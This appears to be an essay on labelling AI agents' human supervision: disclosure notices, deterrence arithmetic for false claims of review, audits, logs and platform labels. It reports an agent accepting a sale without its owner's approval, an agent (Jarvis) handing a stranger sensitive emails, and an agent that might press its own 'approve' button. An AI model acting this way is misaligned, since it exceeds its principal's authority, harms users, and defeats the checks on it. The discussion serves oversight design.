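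Software has to enforce the sentence about rent. Otherwise the assistant may accept a new date, and the tenant will have an email that contradicts its own notice. A dishonest landlord could let the assistant agree to dates and later use the notice to disown the ones he didn't like.

A phone notice has to be shorter. If Maya's agent rings the dealership about her car, it could open with:

> Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for Maya Chen, who would like to book a car service. She isn't on the line. I can hold a time for her, but the booking isn't final until she confirms the drop-off and collection times herself.

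This takes about 17 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The agent can wait until the end of the call to give Maya's number and the time by which she will answer. The receptionist who offered Friday at 8am would know to send Maya the 5pm collection time before turning another customer away.

If Maya joins or leaves the call partway through, the notice is out of date, so the receptionist should also be able to ask. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that a conversational AI should give a clear answer whenever someone asks if it is an AI. Developers could apply the same rule to "Is anyone listening?", but the language model may not be able to answer correctly unless the calling software reports whether Maya has the call open on her phone.

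### When a false claim pays

A sender may be tempted to claim supervision that didn't happen. Let *g* be what a sender gains from one false claim, *q* the probability that someone catches it, and *F* the penalty if they do. A false claim costs *qF* on average, so it doesn't pay if

*qF* ≥ *g*

Suppose it costs Hillview Lettings $2 in staff time to check an email. If Hillview adds "Priya checked this" to an email that nobody opened, it saves $2. The penalty needed to make this unprofitable depends on how people find out:

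| How false claims come to light | Share caught | Smallest penalty that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One email in 200 is wrong, and one wrong email in 20 leads a tenant to discover that nobody checked | 1 in 4,000 | $8,000 |
| An auditor investigates one email in 500 | 1 in 500 | $1,000 |
| An auditor investigates one email in 50 | 1 in 50 | $100 |
| Software compares every claim with a log and catches half of the false ones | 1 in 2 | $4 |

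The lowest fine in New York City's proposed customer-service rule is $525. If the city caught about one false claim in 260, that fine would cancel out the $2 gain from each false claim.

The gain may be larger than the saved staff time. If "Priya checked this" also persuades one recipient in ten to sign a contract worth $50 in profit, *g* rises to $7, and every penalty in the table must be 3.5 times as large.

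Large senders are easier to deter than the table suggests. If a company makes 10,000 false claims and an auditor investigates one in 500, at least one will almost certainly be caught. A single penalty of just over $20,000 for the whole practice would then be enough to remove the company's gain. Anonymous senders are much harder to deter because nobody can collect the penalty from them. IDs and human-backing credentials can't show that an agent is supervised, but they would help by making it possible to punish someone for lying about it.

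Catching more false claims is also fairer than raising the penalty. Staff sometimes mistakenly believe they checked a message. With an $8,000 penalty for each mistake, a careful company might never tell customers that it checks anything.

### Audits, logs and labels set by the platform

The condition deters false claims, but "Priya approved this email" is true even if she clicked without reading. An auditor could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands and Biro and colleagues did with drafts for doctors. Suppose the auditor adds 100 faulty drafts to Priya's queue over a few months and stops any she approves before they reach a tenant. If she catches 70, her true detection rate for such errors is probably between 60% and 80%. Publishing that figure would tell Hillview's tenants more than a claim that staff review every message.

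A log of how long Priya had each email open and what she changed would cost less than an audit, but she could leave an email open without reading it. Schrock notes that human approval is typically a click recorded in a database that the approval system's operator controls and can alter. Hillview could prevent later changes by sending signed copies of each entry to an outside company, but this wouldn't prevent false entries from being recorded. Detailed logs also put staff under surveillance, and Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which workers resisted this kind of record-keeping.

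A label that the platform sets doesn't depend on what the principal says or believes. In the Toronto keyboard sale, Matt Robb thought he would approve each pickup himself, so if Meta had asked him whether he was supervising Muse's sales, he might have honestly said yes. But Meta's systems could have detected that Muse had accepted the offer without asking him, and added "The seller hasn't seen this yet" to the message with the pickup time. The buyer could then have waited for Robb to reply.

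Platform labels also have weaknesses. If someone reviewed and approved a draft outside the app, the platform would wrongly label it unapproved, though this error at least makes recipients more careful. An agent that controls its user's computer might press the "approve" button itself, which AP2 tries to prevent by keeping language models out of the trusted surface. If businesses hang up on unattended agents, a platform company that sells such agents has a reason to define "supervised" loosely, so its labels need outside audits too.

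Some agents have no platform. People can run an agent on their own computer, as MJ Rathbun's operator apparently did, and choose what it reports. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could admit agents without an ID but limit how much they can do. A marketplace could similarly let unlabelled agents ask questions but not agree to pickups.

### Telling strangers that nobody is watching

Dishonest people can also read an honest notice, and if they learn from it that nobody is supervising an agent, they know they can keep trying to exploit it. In one of their tests, Shapira and colleagues gave an agent called Jarvis an inbox containing bank details and other sensitive information. Someone who was not its owner asked for the emails, and Jarvis returned them unredacted. When the same person asked it to check whether it had left anything out, it did that too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*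 (2025) similarly warns that IDs could let attackers target particular agents and their users. Experiments in which people took advantage of cooperative AI partners suggest that some ordinary counterparties would also exploit an unsupervised agent.

Keeping quiet about whether a human is supervising the agent offers only modest protection, because a thief can find out by sending odd requests at three in the morning and seeing whether anyone objects. But it may deter people who would cheat only if it looked easy.

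Suppose a furniture shop's agent deals with 1,000 customers, of whom 10 are dishonest. A notice that no human is supervising the agent raises the number who try to trick it from 3 to 6. Each attempt costs the shop $50 on average, so the notice costs it $150. The agent also misinforms one customer in 200, or about five of the honest ones, and each error costs the customer $100. If the notice makes half of them check first, it saves them $250. Customers and shop together are $100 better off, but the shop is $150 worse off, so it has a reason to stay silent. If the agent gave away an average of $500 at each attempt, the notice would cost the shop $1,500, far more than it saves customers.

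Before the shop announces that nobody is watching the agent, it should therefore limit what the agent can give away. AP2's signed limits do this for payments. For other promises, the shop could have its software hold any unusual discount until a person approves it.

The shop could also supervise calls at random. If staff listen live to one call in five and the shop tells callers so, callers know there is a 20% chance that someone is listening, but anyone planning to abuse the system can't tell which calls are unsupervised.

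A private person can't hire staff to listen to her agent's calls, but she can often have the agent leave out the sensitive part of what it says. Maya's agent could omit "She isn't on the line" and still say that the booking is provisional until she confirms the times. The receptionist would know not to turn another customer away, and a stranger who answered the phone would not learn whether Maya was listening.
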